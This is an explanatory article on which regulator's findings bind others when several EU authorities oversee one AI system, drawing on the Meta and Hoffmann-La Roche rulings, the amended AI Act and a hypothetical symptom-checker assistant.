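# Which regulator's safety finding binds when several oversee one AI system

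## What does it mean for one regulator's finding to bind another?

More than one regulator usually oversees an AI system. A chatbot that gives health advice can fall under a privacy authority, a competition authority, the body that checks medical products and, in the European Union, the AI Office. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises certain AI systems and all general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which developers can build into many different systems. Each of these authorities can make a finding about the same chatbot, meaning a formal conclusion that it is unsafe, that it breaks a rule or that it meets the requirements.

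When two authorities examine the same system and disagree, the second may have to accept the first one's finding, may only have to consult the first, or may be free to ignore the finding. The rules on this are spread across statutes, court rulings, and agreements between regulators, though the agreements usually have no legal force.

### Why one system has several regulators

Legislators wrote each relevant law to protect a different interest. The EU AI Act bans certain practices, puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and sets requirements for AI systems in categories it singles out as high-risk. Those requirements address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer. The EU Digital Services Act (DSA) requires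 the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create and to undergo audits.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) concerns a dispute between Meta and the German competition authority that involved two older bodies of law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a lawful ground for using personal data, and prohibits using sensitive data, such as health data, unless an exception applies. Competition law forbids a company that dominates a market from abusing that position.

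These laws differ in purpose as well as topic. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, a comparison for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the AI Act as product-safety regulation and the GDPR as a law that directly protects a fundamental right. A product-safety official checks whether the system works and whether it hurts anyone, while a privacy official checks whether the company was entitled to hold the data in the first place. A system can pass the first test and fail the second without either official having made a mistake.

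The legislators also did not mean the AI Act to displace older laws. Its current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves consumer-protection and product-safety law unaffected, as well as the GDPR apart from two narrow provisions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 9*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, also leaves fundamental rights and employment law unaffected. DATUREX's *Recital 45*, another of these paragraphs, keeps existing prohibitions under competition and non-discrimination law in force.

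The law firm CMS argues in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that one AI regulator can't handle everything, because AI is present in every sector and nobody can supervise banks any longer without supervising the AI they use. The around 2,000 market surveillance authorities, which include the Greek recycling agency, are national bodies that check products already on the market and can restrict or withdraw them. Another 208 bodies protect fundamental rights. Each body acts only within its own field, but CMS expects them to interpret the same Act differently, at least in the early years.

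### A symptom checker and its examiners

Suppose a company has trained a general-purpose language model and used it to build an assistant for the public. People describe their symptoms, and the assistant suggests likely conditions and what to do about them. Similar products have European certificates as medical devices. Ada Health's symptom-assessment software is certified in class IIa, as Med-Tech News reported in *Ada Health receives Class II certification under MDR*. Prof. Valmed, a language-model chatbot for medical professionals, is certified in the higher-risk class IIb, according to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*.

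Small details can determine whether the assistant is a medical device, and so whether a medical regulator has any say. British government guidance, *Appendix 1 symptom checkers*, counts software as a device if it indicates how likely each matching condition is. Software that lists every match alphabetically, or only tells the user to see a doctor, probably is not a device. This distinction is harder to apply to language models. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from a British programme that tests regulation on real AI medical products, points out that the manufacturer's intent does not always determine what a language model produces. An assistant meant only to send people to the right clinic may still offer a diagnosis.

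Suppose the assistant ranks conditions by likelihood and the company sells it in the EU as a class IIa device. These are its possible examiners:

| Who | What they would ask |
|---|---|
| Notified body (an outside certifier that assesses products before sale) and medical-device authority | Is the advice clinically safe, and does the assistant perform as the company claims? |
| Market surveillance authority under the AI Act | Does the assistant meet the high-risk requirements on bias, robustness, security and transparency? |
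| AI Office | Has the company met its duties for the underlying model? |
| Data protection authority | On what ground does the company collect people's symptoms, and which exception allows it to use health data? |
| Equality body | Does the assistant miss illness more often in some groups of patients than in others? |
| Competition authority | Does the company dominate a market, and is it using the assistant or its terms of use to abuse that position? |
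| European Commission under the DSA | If the assistant is part of a very large platform, what risks does it add there, and what has the company done about them? |

The first two rows are distinct on the official view, though they look like duplicates. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), which advises on EU device law, explains that this law does not explicitly address risks specific to AI, so both sets of rules apply at once. RAPS's *Navigating convergence and divergence*, an article from an association of regulatory professionals, calls device law the *lex specialis*, the more specific rule. That label can mislead because lawyers often use it for a rule that displaces the general one, and here the general rule still applies.

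The split between the second and third rows is odder. A company that makes both the model and the system ordinarily answers to the AI Office for both. An exception for medical devices and certain other products returns oversight of the assistant to national authorities, while the AI Office still oversees the model. If the assistant recommends a wrong dose, the fault may lie in the model or in the system built on it.

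The rules in the table are still changing. The high-risk duties for AI in medical devices do not start until 2 August 2028, and they may never apply to the assistant in their present form. A Commission proposal of December 2025 would exempt medical devices from all but a few provisions of the AI Act, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The European Parliament planned to vote on the device-law revision this December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

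### From exclusive competence to no effect

One authority's finding can affect another authority in five ways, from strongest to weakest.

The strongest form is exclusive competence, where only one authority may decide a given question. Strictly speaking, nothing is bound in this case, because no other authority can make a decision on that question. For example, the Commission has exclusive competence over the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, so a national authority that suspects a breach of those duties cannot make its own finding. This exclusivity applies to the question rather than the whole system, so it does not stop a privacy authority from examining the same model under the GDPR.

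A binding finding is one that another authority or court must accept without re-deciding it. In the Meta case, the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed a competition authority to consider whether a company's data terms comply with the GDPR if this is necessary to establish an abuse of dominance. But the competition authority "cannot depart from a decision" that the competent privacy authority has already made on those terms or similar ones. The Court based this rule on the duty of sincere cooperation, the EU treaty obligation on public authorities to assist one another and not undermine one another's tasks.

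A rebuttable presumption is weaker. Other authorities must accept the finding unless they show the contrary. If a Dutch authority finds the symptom checker non-compliant and a presumption applies in Spain, the Spanish authority starts from non-compliance. It can reach the opposite result, but only if it shows, for example through its own tests, that the symptom checker complies. Under a partly similar rule in the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's own cybersecurity requirements. But that rule does not mention contrary proof, and it depends on the manufacturer's compliance with the other law rather than on an authority's finding.

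A weaker obligation is to consult another authority or take its view into account. The Meta ruling also requires the competition authority to consult the privacy authority and seek its cooperation if the privacy authority has not yet decided. The competition authority may proceed if the privacy authority raises no objection or does not reply within a reasonable time. Under the AI Act, a national authority with good reason to suspect a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request but need not agree to it. In practice, it must answer within four months and give reasons if it declines. The Act's requirement that market surveillance authorities and fundamental-rights bodies cooperate closely and share information is weaker still, since the European Parliament and Council expressly preserved the powers and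 independence of each.

At the weakest level, a finding has no legal effect on the other authority, which may ignore it. This applies unless a rule provides otherwise. An official may still find another regulator's report persuasive, but has no obligation to follow it.

The same finding can fall at different points on this scale for different bodies. If a privacy authority decides that the symptom checker's data terms break the GDPR, a competition authority examining those terms cannot depart from that decision. But the decision is irrelevant to a notified body assessing whether the symptom checker recognises appendicitis.

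### Facts, legal conclusions and clearances

A regulator's findings can include facts, such as "The assistant recommended a wrong dose in 30 of 1,000 test conversations", and legal conclusions, such as "The assistant breaks the AI Act's accuracy requirement". A finding of fact can be useful to regulators applying any law, but a legal conclusion applies only under the law whose test was used. For example, an equality body might adopt the finding of 30 errors, notice that 25 of them concerned women, and draw a conclusion that the first authority never considered.

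Many safety findings mix fact and judgment. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and both parts are in some sense factual. Deciding how much risk is too much requires a further judgment. Two regulators can agree on the 30 errors and still disagree about whether the assistant is unsafe, and making the first regulator's facts binding would not end that dispute.

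The AI Office may use the information it collects with its investigative powers over AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act. A fact that would help a privacy authority therefore does not automatically reach that authority in usable form.

A clearance also differs from a finding of danger in that it shows only that a system met certain requirements. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 64* gives the general rule that a company may sell a product in the EU only if the product complies with all the EU product laws that apply to it. The symptom checker could therefore pass under one law and still be kept off the market for failing another. The AI Act also allows authorities to act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. Clearances also go out of date. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* warns that frequent updates make it hard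 to keep a current picture of a device's safety, which gives a second authority a decent reason not to rely on last year's certificate.

### Conflict and divergence

A company can sometimes obey two regulators who disagree. Suppose the notified body certifies the symptom checker with a feature that remembers earlier conversations, and a privacy authority then forbids the company to keep them. This is mere divergence, in which one authority permits what the other forbids. The certificate doesn't require anyone to use the memory feature, so the company can satisfy both authorities by obeying the stricter one. If the assistant relied on the feature to catch a user's penicillin allergy, switching it off makes the assistant worse and may require a new assessment. But the company can always withdraw the product without disobeying either authority.

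Two authorities conflict only where obeying one means disobeying the other, so at least one of them must have ordered the company to do something. This is conceivable under the AI Act, which lets the AI Office order a company to retain all data the Office considers necessary to assess the compliance of systems it supervises. The symptom checker falls outside that power because it is a medical device, but a general chatbot from the same company would fall within it. Suppose the AI Office orders the company to keep the chatbot's conversation records, and a data protection authority orders it to erase them because the company never had a lawful ground to collect them. Withdrawing the chatbot would not resolve the conflict, since the records would still exist.

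This hypothetical example may be less stark than it looks. In the Meta case, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a legal obligation can justify the use of personal data, though only as far as strictly necessary. A retention order might therefore provide the missing legal ground for keeping at least some of the records. But how much is strictly necessary is a question under the GDPR, which the AI Act does not change, so the AI Office's answer would not automatically bind the privacy authority.

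Legislators can also remove a conflict in advance. To check whether the symptom checker works less well for some ethnic groups, the company may need to know its users' ethnicity, which is sensitive data under the GDPR. The amended AI Act exceptionally permits the use of such data to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends first.

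## Can a competition authority decide a question that belongs to another regulator?

A competition authority sometimes has to answer a question from another regulator's field to decide its own case. It may need to determine whether a dominant company's data terms break privacy law to decide whether the company abused its position through them. In a case about whether two drug companies misled doctors, it may need to know how risky a drug is. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on a case of each kind, and the two rulings are not entirely consistent.

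### The German case against Facebook

Facebook is free for private users and earns money from advertising matched to detailed profiles of them. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2023), Facebook's owner, Meta, built those profiles partly from data on users' visits to other websites and apps and their use of its other services, such as Instagram and WhatsApp. It linked all of this data to their Facebook accounts. Users agreed to this when they clicked "Sign up", and they could not use Facebook without agreeing.

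On 6 February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, prohibited Meta from making access to Facebook depend on the processing of data from outside Facebook. The decision covered private users living in Germany. Meta needed their consent to process such data, and consent would not count if users had to give it to get access.

The Bundeskartellamt acted under the German ban on abusing a dominant position, but its argument relied on privacy law. It reasoned that the terms resulted from Meta's dominance and were an abuse because the processing was inconsistent with the values underlying the GDPR. In particular, it found that neither the GDPR's list of lawful grounds nor its exceptions for sensitive data could justify the processing.

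Five days later, Meta went to the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf, objecting that only privacy authorities may apply the GDPR. The structure of the GDPR gave this objection some force. Independent data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and when a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main establishment acts as lead authority. For Meta that was the Irish Data Protection Commission. The Bundeskartellamt had no role in this system. The Düsseldorf court had doubts and referred the question to the CJEU in 2021. It also asked whether the answer would change if the Irish authority were investigating the same terms at the same time.

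The CJEU sided with the Bundeskartellamt on 4 July 2023. It noted that no EU legislation sets out how competition and privacy authorities should cooperate, and that nothing in the GDPR prevents a competition authority from finding that a dominant company's data processing breaks the GDPR. A competition authority has to establish whether a company is using methods other than normal competition, and the Court held that GDPR compliance can be "a vital clue" to that. Companies in the digital economy compete through their access to personal data, so excluding privacy rules from competition cases would ignore how these companies compete and weaken competition law.

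The Court also explained that the Bundeskartellamt had not taken over the privacy authorities' job, because a competition authority notes a GDPR breach only to establish an abuse and then orders remedies under competition law. It therefore performs none of the tasks that the GDPR assigns to privacy authorities and uses none of their powers. The legal distinction is clear, but a company might struggle to notice it, since the Bundeskartellamt had ordered Meta to obtain valid consent, which a privacy authority could well have ordered too. The more practical limit is that the GDPR finding must be necessary to establish the abuse, so a competition authority can't search for privacy breaches in general.

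### How the consultation works

Since no specific rule existed, the Court built a procedure out of the duty of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before examining a company's conduct under the GDPR, the competition authority must check whether the competent national privacy authority, the lead authority or the CJEU has already decided on that conduct or on similar conduct.
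2. If such a decision exists, the competition authority cannot depart from it. It remains free to draw its own conclusions under competition law.
3. The competition authority must consult the privacy authorities if it doubts what an existing decision covers, if they are examining the same or similar conduct at that moment, or if nobody has investigated and it suspects a breach. The aim is to settle its doubts or to determine whether it must wait for their decision.
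4. The privacy authority must respond within a reasonable time. It has to share information that could settle the doubts or, where appropriate, announce that it will start the GDPR's own cooperation procedure to reach a decision.
5. If the privacy authorities do not object, or do not reply within a reasonable time, the competition authority may continue.

Under the second step, the competition authority must accept the other regulator's finding, but it still decides for itself whether the company broke competition law. If a privacy authority has decided that the symptom checker's data terms are lawful, the competition authority cannot call them a breach of the GDPR, but it might still find that the company used them to shut out rivals. If the privacy authority has found a breach, the competition authority still has to prove that the company is dominant and abused its dominance.

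The Bundeskartellamt consulted privacy regulators before it had any guidance on how to do so. In October and November 2018 it contacted the German federal privacy commissioner, the commissioner in Hamburg and the Irish authority. They confirmed that they were not investigating similar facts and raised no objection. The CJEU concluded that the Bundeskartellamt appeared to have met its duty to cooperate, subject to a check by the Düsseldorf court. The Court's formal answer also bars a competition authority from departing from a privacy regulator's decision, but the case did not test that rule because there was no such decision.

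The dispute ended in negotiation. The Bundeskartellamt reported in *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024) that it had negotiated with Meta over concrete measures during the years of litigation. It said that Germany's Federal Court of Justice (in 2020) and the CJEU had both backed its position on matters of principle. It closed the case on 10 October 2024, more than five and a half years after its decision. Murray (2024), in the Reuters article *German cartel office ends proceedings against Meta*, quoted the authority's president, Andreas Mundt, as saying that Facebook users no longer had to consent to unlimited collection of their data from elsewhere.

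The Bundeskartellamt concluded that Meta's account centre, where users choose whether to combine their data, allows a largely free and informed choice. In *Proceedings against Meta/Facebook*, it explained that it had applied the standards of its 2019 decision and that other laws might be stricter. One of these is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts special duties on the largest platforms.

### What the Court left out

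The Court did not define "similar" conduct. Suppose a privacy authority rules on the symptom checker's terms in March, and in June the company rewrites them so that it can train its next model on users' conversations. The March decision would cover a practice that nobody has examined if "similar" is read broadly, but a narrow reading could let a competition authority avoid following almost any privacy decision by pointing to a small difference. The duty to consult when in doubt helps, because the authority that made the decision can explain what it examined. But the Court did not say whether that explanation is also binding.

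It is also unclear what happens if the privacy authority disagrees later. Suppose it never replies, the competition authority finds a breach and bans the terms, and a year later the privacy authority decides that the terms are lawful. The ban could be defended on the grounds that the competition authority followed the procedure and the company had the chance to appeal. But the ban now rests on a reading of the GDPR that the competent authority has rejected, and the duty of sincere cooperation still applies. The case for reopening seems stronger for an order that still restricts the company than for a fine it has already paid, but this is an inference from the general duty, and the Court did not address it.

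The Court did not say how long a "reasonable time" is. It allowed the competition authority to continue if nobody objects, but did not specify whether an objection is a veto or only a reason to wait, or how long the authority would have to wait. A privacy authority that objects and then does nothing could hold up a competition case for years.

Another gap arises when a privacy authority needs an answer from competition law. The CJEU held in the same ruling that users can validly consent to data processing by a dominant company, but that dominance is an important factor in whether their consent was free. A privacy authority may therefore need to know whether a company is dominant. The Court's formal answers contain no matching procedure for this, although the duty of sincere cooperation presumably applies here too.

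### How commentators read the ruling

Critics focused on the substance. The day after the judgment, Ribera Martínez (2023) wrote in *Getting Clued Into The Interplay Between Data Protection Regulation and Competition Law* that the Court "shies away from the main points of contention" about the limits of using the GDPR in competition cases. *As Meta awoke one day from uneasy dreams it found itself transformed…*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon, called the German approach an "idiosyncratic blending" of data protection and competition law.

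Defenders were more interested in the procedure. A commentary in PYMNTS welcomed the confirmation that privacy standards can matter in competition cases, but found the general framework for coordination more remarkable and less expected. Van de Waerdt (2023) also approved, and suggested that the same reasoning could apply when the European Commission enforces competition law, even though the case arose under German law.

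These readings are compatible because the Court was fairly precise about whom a competition authority must ask but quite vague about what a privacy breach proves. It held that a breach can be a vital clue "depending on the circumstances", but did not describe those circumstances. Practice does not seem to have clarified them. Speakers discussed the aftermath of the ruling at a March 2026 conference of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy authorities. Digital Watch's *EDPB summarises conference on cross-regulatory cooperation in the EU* reports that they advised considering data protection in competition analysis only when relevant and case by case, which is about what the Court had already required three years earlier.

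### A disputed safety question: Avastin and Lucentis

Privacy compliance is mostly a legal question. The CJEU's 2018 *Hoffmann-La Roche* ruling is closer to AI safety because it concerned the risks of a medicine. The American company Genentech had developed two drugs, Avastin and Lucentis. Its parent, Roche, sold Avastin outside the United States, and Novartis sold Lucentis under licence. The European Commission authorised Avastin for certain cancers in 2005 and Lucentis for eye diseases in 2007. Lucentis had been slow to get its authorisation, and in the meantime doctors in Italy prescribed Avastin for eye diseases (Treacy 2018, *Misleading Information and Competition Law*). This was off-label use, meaning use for a purpose the authorisation does not cover. Many doctors continued after Lucentis arrived because Avastin was cheaper.

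In February 2014 the Italian competition authority, the AGCM, fined Roche about €90.6 million and Novartis about €92 million. It found that they had agreed to exaggerate the risks of using Avastin in the eye so that doctors would switch to Lucentis. The AGCM put the extra cost to the Italian health service at about €45 million in 2012 alone.

The AGCM's decision stated that the two drugs were equivalent in all respects for treating eye diseases, which seems like a question for a medicines regulator. The Italian medicines agency (AIFA) had already stopped paying for Avastin's use in the eye. It took the last step in October 2012, after the Commission added certain eye side effects to Avastin's official product summary. Eight days after the fines, AIFA (2014) published its own "regulatory clarifications" about the two drugs.

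Roche and Novartis appealed, and Italy's Council of State asked the CJEU, among other things, whether the medicines authorities' decisions determine which drugs compete with each other in a way that binds the competition authority. They do not, as the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2018) summarised the answer, so long as other conditions are met. The CJEU's *F. Hoffmann-La Roche and Others* (2018) divided the questions between the authorities as follows:

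| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Did doctors prescribe Avastin, and did suppliers repackage it for the eye, under lawful conditions? | Medicines authorities or national courts. The competition authority must take account of any result they have reached. |
| Should the official product summary change, or should Avastin lose its authorisation? | Only the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the Commission |
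| Did doctors in fact treat the two drugs as substitutes? | The competition authority |
| Did the companies agree to spread misleading information about risks in order to reduce competition? | The competition authority, subject to review by the national court |

In principle, illegally made or sold medicines do not count as competing with legal ones. Roche argued that suppliers had repackaged most of the Avastin for off-label use in bulk, without the necessary authorisation. But no medicines authority or court had established this when the AGCM made its decision. The Court held that the AGCM could place both drugs in the same market despite the uncertainty about legality, since doctors were frequently prescribing Avastin for eye conditions.

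The Court considered what the companies had claimed and why, rather than how dangerous Avastin was in the eye. Their information would be misleading if it was less complete and accurate than the law required and had two purposes. One was to confuse the EMA and the Commission into listing the side effects as adverse reactions, so that Roche could launch a campaign about them. The other was to inflate the public's perception of the risks while the science was uncertain. The Italian court had to establish whether these were the purposes.

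Two features of medicines law made this easier. Roche had asked for certain side effects to be listed under "adverse reactions" in the product summary, but the EMA and the Commission agreed only to mention them under special warnings and precautions. The AGCM could use that refusal as evidence that the risks had been exaggerated, without running a clinical study. Also, only the holder of a drug's authorisation has to report the drug's risks, so Novartis had no such duty for Avastin. The Court considered that Novartis's involvement in the warnings might show that they served some purpose other than safety.

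The Council of State ruled against the companies in July 2019, according to *Avastin-Lucentis* (2019) by Altroconsumo, the consumer organisation that took part in the case. Roche and Novartis then tried to reopen that judgment, arguing that it did not follow the CJEU's interpretation. Italian procedural law did not allow this, which led to another reference to the CJEU, case C-261/21.

### Two rulings that pull apart

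Under *Meta*, a competition authority may apply the GDPR itself if nobody has decided the question yet, but any existing decision binds it. Under *Hoffmann-La Roche*, it may not verify compliance with the rules on prescribing and repackaging medicines. If a medicines authority has verified compliance, the competition authority must "take account of the outcome" by assessing its effects on supply and demand. This duty is weaker than the ban in *Meta* on departing from an existing decision.

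The CJEU did not mention *Hoffmann-La Roche* when it answered the question about competition authorities in *Meta*, so reconciling the two judgments involves some guesswork. The most plausible explanation is that the breach of the GDPR was part of the case against Meta, while the legality of repackaging was only background to the case against Roche. To prove that data terms are abusive because they break the GDPR, an authority must decide whether they do, but it can describe how doctors choose between two drugs without knowing whether every sale was lawful.

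### Would this apply to AI safety findings?

The duty to consult should carry over easily to AI. Article 4(3) applies to every national administrative authority in every area that EU law covers, and the Court relied on it because no specific rules existed. By the same reasoning, a competition authority that needs to know whether the symptom checker meets the AI Act's accuracy requirement would have to ask the responsible market surveillance authority. The AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to report relevant information to competition authorities, but that duty doesn't determine how much weight the recipient must give the information.

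Privacy authorities have already extended the duty of consultation to platform regulation. The EDPB concluded in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that platform regulators and privacy authorities should consult each other whenever one of them examines conduct under the other's law. It hoped this would avoid inconsistent decisions and the risk of double punishment. DOT Europe, a trade association of internet companies, called this a very important statement in its reply to the draft, but also complained that the procedural basis of the guidelines lacked transparency. The guidelines are evidence of how the duty is spreading, but they come from the authorities that would gain a right to be consulted, and they cannot bind the CJEU.

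An authority can also keep a good deal of freedom when it consults another. In April 2026 the Commission invited the EDPB to comment on its plan for how Google's parent, Alphabet, must share search data with rival search engines under the DMA. The plan raised a privacy question because it depended partly on anonymising users' data. The EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), replied 19 days later, citing sincere cooperation, and encouraged the Commission to incorporate the board's suggestions. The board added that the proposed measures might not achieve anonymisation under the GDPR in other cases, and that the GDPR still applied in full to personal data in the shared material. So the Commission would specify the measures, and the privacy authorities kept their powers. *EU Tech Rules Pit Privacy Against Competition* (Bologa, 2026) describes a conflict between Europe's efforts to open tech markets and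 its strong privacy protections, and consultation of this kind does not remove that conflict.

The ban on departing from another authority's decision is harder to transfer to the AI Act, because it works only if a competition authority can tell whose decision to follow. The GDPR names a competent authority and, for cross-border cases, a lead authority, and it lets the EDPB issue binding decisions in certain disputes between authorities. The AI Act divides supervision between the AI Office and many national bodies, so a competition authority might find two conflicting decisions and have no obvious reason to follow one over the other.

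Privacy authorities also have a constitutional position that AI regulators lack. Article 8(3) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to supervise the use of personal data, and the Charter has no equivalent for product safety. This difference could support giving privacy decisions special status. But in *Meta*, the Court based its rule that a competition authority cannot depart from a privacy decision on sincere cooperation and the risk of divergent interpretations, and both reasons apply equally to the AI Act.

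The duties for general-purpose AI models raise a further difficulty because only the Commission enforces them. Under the reasoning in *Meta*, a national competition authority that notes a breach solely to establish an abuse is not exercising the other regulator's powers, so the Commission's exclusive competence might not prevent this. In *Hoffmann-La Roche*, however, the Court stressed that the EMA and the Commission had exclusive jurisdiction over Avastin's product summary and left that question to them. Neither ruling settles which approach would apply to AI models. Even under *Meta*, the competition authority would have to consult the Commission first and probably could not depart from an existing Commission decision.

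*Hoffmann-La Roche* has a close parallel in AI. Many people could describe their symptoms to a cheap general chatbot that has no certificate as a medical device, much as doctors used Avastin in the eye without an authorisation for that use. Suppose the chatbot's maker has licensed the certified symptom checker to another company, and the two agree to exaggerate the chatbot's dangers so that people pay for the symptom checker. On the Court's reasoning, a competition authority could place both products in the same market if people treat them as substitutes. If a medical-device authority had found that the chatbot's maker was selling it illegally, the competition authority would have to take that finding into account and, in principle, exclude the chatbot from that market.

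Judging whether the warnings were misleading would be harder than it was for Avastin. The AGCM could compare Roche's claims with what the EMA and the Commission had accepted. For the chatbot there may be no official assessment, only the companies' own tests and published research. A competition authority that rejected the warnings on that basis would come close to making a safety finding itself. The ruling gives the authority firmer support for judging whether companies were honest about their evidence, for example whether they hid test results that favoured the chatbot.

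### The joint guidance under way

The Commission and the EDPB are working on guidance that could fill some of these gaps for privacy law. The Commission's competition department and the EDPB agreed to develop it on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and European Data Protection Board agreed to develop joint guidance*. The Commission announced that the guidance would cover selected situations where privacy law matters to a competition assessment or where competition matters to a privacy assessment. It is meant for public authorities as well as businesses, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bodies unite to dissect overlap between competition laws, data privacy rules*.

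The work is at an early stage. In *Stakeholder event on competition and data protection* (2026), the EDPB announced a meeting with interested parties for 29 June, which it later moved to 15 October. By early December 2026, neither body had published a draft.

The questions for the October meeting give some idea of what the guidance may contain. The EDPB (2026) asked participants in which types of competition case data protection should count, and whether a company's market position had played a role in privacy proceedings. It also asked where the two sets of rules had been incompatible, how to resolve such difficulties, and what kind of exchange between authorities would be most useful. It did not ask what counts as similar conduct, how long a reasonable time is, or what should happen when a privacy authority disagrees after the competition authority has decided.

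Related guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR are further along. The Commission and the EDPB received more than 100 contributions on their draft, and the Commission expected to adopt the final version in the last quarter of the year (European Commission, 2026). The two bodies have also been working on joint guidelines on the AI Act and data protection law, according to SCL's *EDPB adopts guidelines on interaction between the DSA and the GDPR*. None of the announced subjects covers a competition authority that needs to resolve a question under the AI Act.

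## Which authority decides under the EU AI Act, and what happens when authorities disagree?

A competition authority that wanted to follow the responsible AI regulator's finding would first have to identify that regulator. Under the AI Act, this depends on what the system does, who made its underlying model and sometimes who is using it. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the allocation by giving the AI Office sole power to enforce the Act against the makers of many systems built on general-purpose models.

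If two countries' authorities disagree about a system, the Commission can settle the matter for the whole EU. A national authority that disagrees with the AI Office can ask it to act, but has few other options under the Act.

### The national authorities

By default, a national market surveillance authority decides whether an AI system complies with the Act. Member states designate these authorities under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products, which the AI Act extends to AI systems. The consolidated text of that regulation (European Union, 2024) lets them demand documents, inspect premises unannounced, buy samples under a false identity and order recalls. For high-risk systems, the AI Act also gives them full access to the data used in development, and to the source code if testing and documents prove insufficient.

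Some systems go to a more specialised authority. The amended Act, in the version marked up by Osborne Clarke, allocates them as follows:

| High-risk AI system | Authority |
|---|---|
| Part of a regulated product such as a medical device or a lift | The authority that already checks those products |
| A financial institution's system, if directly connected with its financial services | The financial supervisor |
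| Biometric systems used in policing, border control or justice, and other listed systems for policing, migration, justice and elections | The data protection authority, or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence |

Member states may depart from the first two rows if they ensure coordination with the specialised authority. The finance rule covers only AI used to provide financial services, so the financial supervisor oversees a bank's system for deciding who gets a loan but not its system for deciding who gets a job. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions when they use AI, except for the CJEU when it acts as a court.

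### What only the AI Office decides

The AI Office has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the same company, or another company in its corporate group, developed. It also has exclusive competence over AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine under the DSA.

The rule on shared makers has four exceptions, in which national authorities keep control:

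- systems related to products under the EU product laws that the Act lists in its Annex I, including medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)"
- systems for the administration of justice

The third exception is badly drafted because its condition refers to Article 74(6), the rule on financial supervisors, which no police system could fall under. The sensible reading is that the condition limits only the exception for financial institutions. Even on that reading, the third exception covers only systems that the police themselves provide. If a company builds a crime-analysis tool on its own model and sells it to the police, the AI Office appears to supervise the company, while a data protection authority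 or its equivalent supervises the police as users.

The text attaches these exceptions only to the rule for systems that share a maker with their model, not to the rule on very large platforms. The European Parliament and Council explained that national authorities should stay responsible in certain cases, particularly where a sector already has its own supervision. Read literally, though, the text makes the AI Office responsible for a medical device once someone builds it into a very large platform.

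The AI Office's exclusive competence is also limited to the companies that provide these systems and users in the same corporate group. National authorities still supervise other deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work. Two authorities can therefore examine the same system under the Act, with the AI Office checking the company that made it and a national authority checking the hospital or employer that uses it.

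If a company builds a system on another company's model, the national authority supervises the system and the AI Office supervises the model. If the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever information the Office considers relevant within 30 days. Under Article 88, the authority can also ask the Commission to use the Commission's powers over the model where this is necessary and proportionate to help the authority do its job. If the system is general-purpose and people can use it directly for a high-risk task, the authority must cooperate with the AI Office in evaluating it.

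### Two assistants from the same company

The exception for regulated products keeps the symptom checker under national supervision. Each country's medical-device authority normally decides whether the checker meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements, while the AI Office oversees only the model.

Suppose the company uses the same model to build a hiring assistant that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is also a high-risk use under the Act, but the assistant is not a regulated product and no other exception applies. The AI Office therefore supervises the company. If a shop in Dublin uses the assistant to choose its staff, an Irish authority supervises the shop.

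This difference in supervision has little to do with how dangerous each assistant is. Both rank possibilities, and both could treat women worse than men. National authorities supervise the symptom checker because specialised ones already exist for medical devices. The AI Office supervises the hiring assistant because one company made both the model and the assistant. If the company replaced its own model with one licensed from a competitor, the hiring assistant would move to national supervision, even if applicants noticed no change. Article 75, which sets out the AI Office's competence, does not specify what happens to an open investigation if the company switches models.

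The division also affects who learns about problems. Makers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights, to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. Makers of systems under the AI Office report to the Office instead, which passes the information to the authority where the maker or its representative is based. If such a company is based in Ireland and its hiring assistant illegally rejects applicants in Portugal, the Irish authority is informed automatically, but the Portuguese authority may not be.

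### Asking the AI Office to act

Suppose the Portuguese authority learns of the rejections from applicants' complaints and suspects a fault in the assistant itself. It can investigate the Portuguese employers, but it cannot use the AI Act to order the company to fix or withdraw the assistant. It can ask the AI Office to assess the matter.

The request goes through Portugal's single point of contact, the body that represents the country's AI authorities to the rest of the EU. It must name the company and set out the facts, the provisions the authority believes the company broke, and the reasons for its suspicion. The authority needs "well-founded and sufficient reasons", which may be hard to provide if the AI Office holds the most useful documents.

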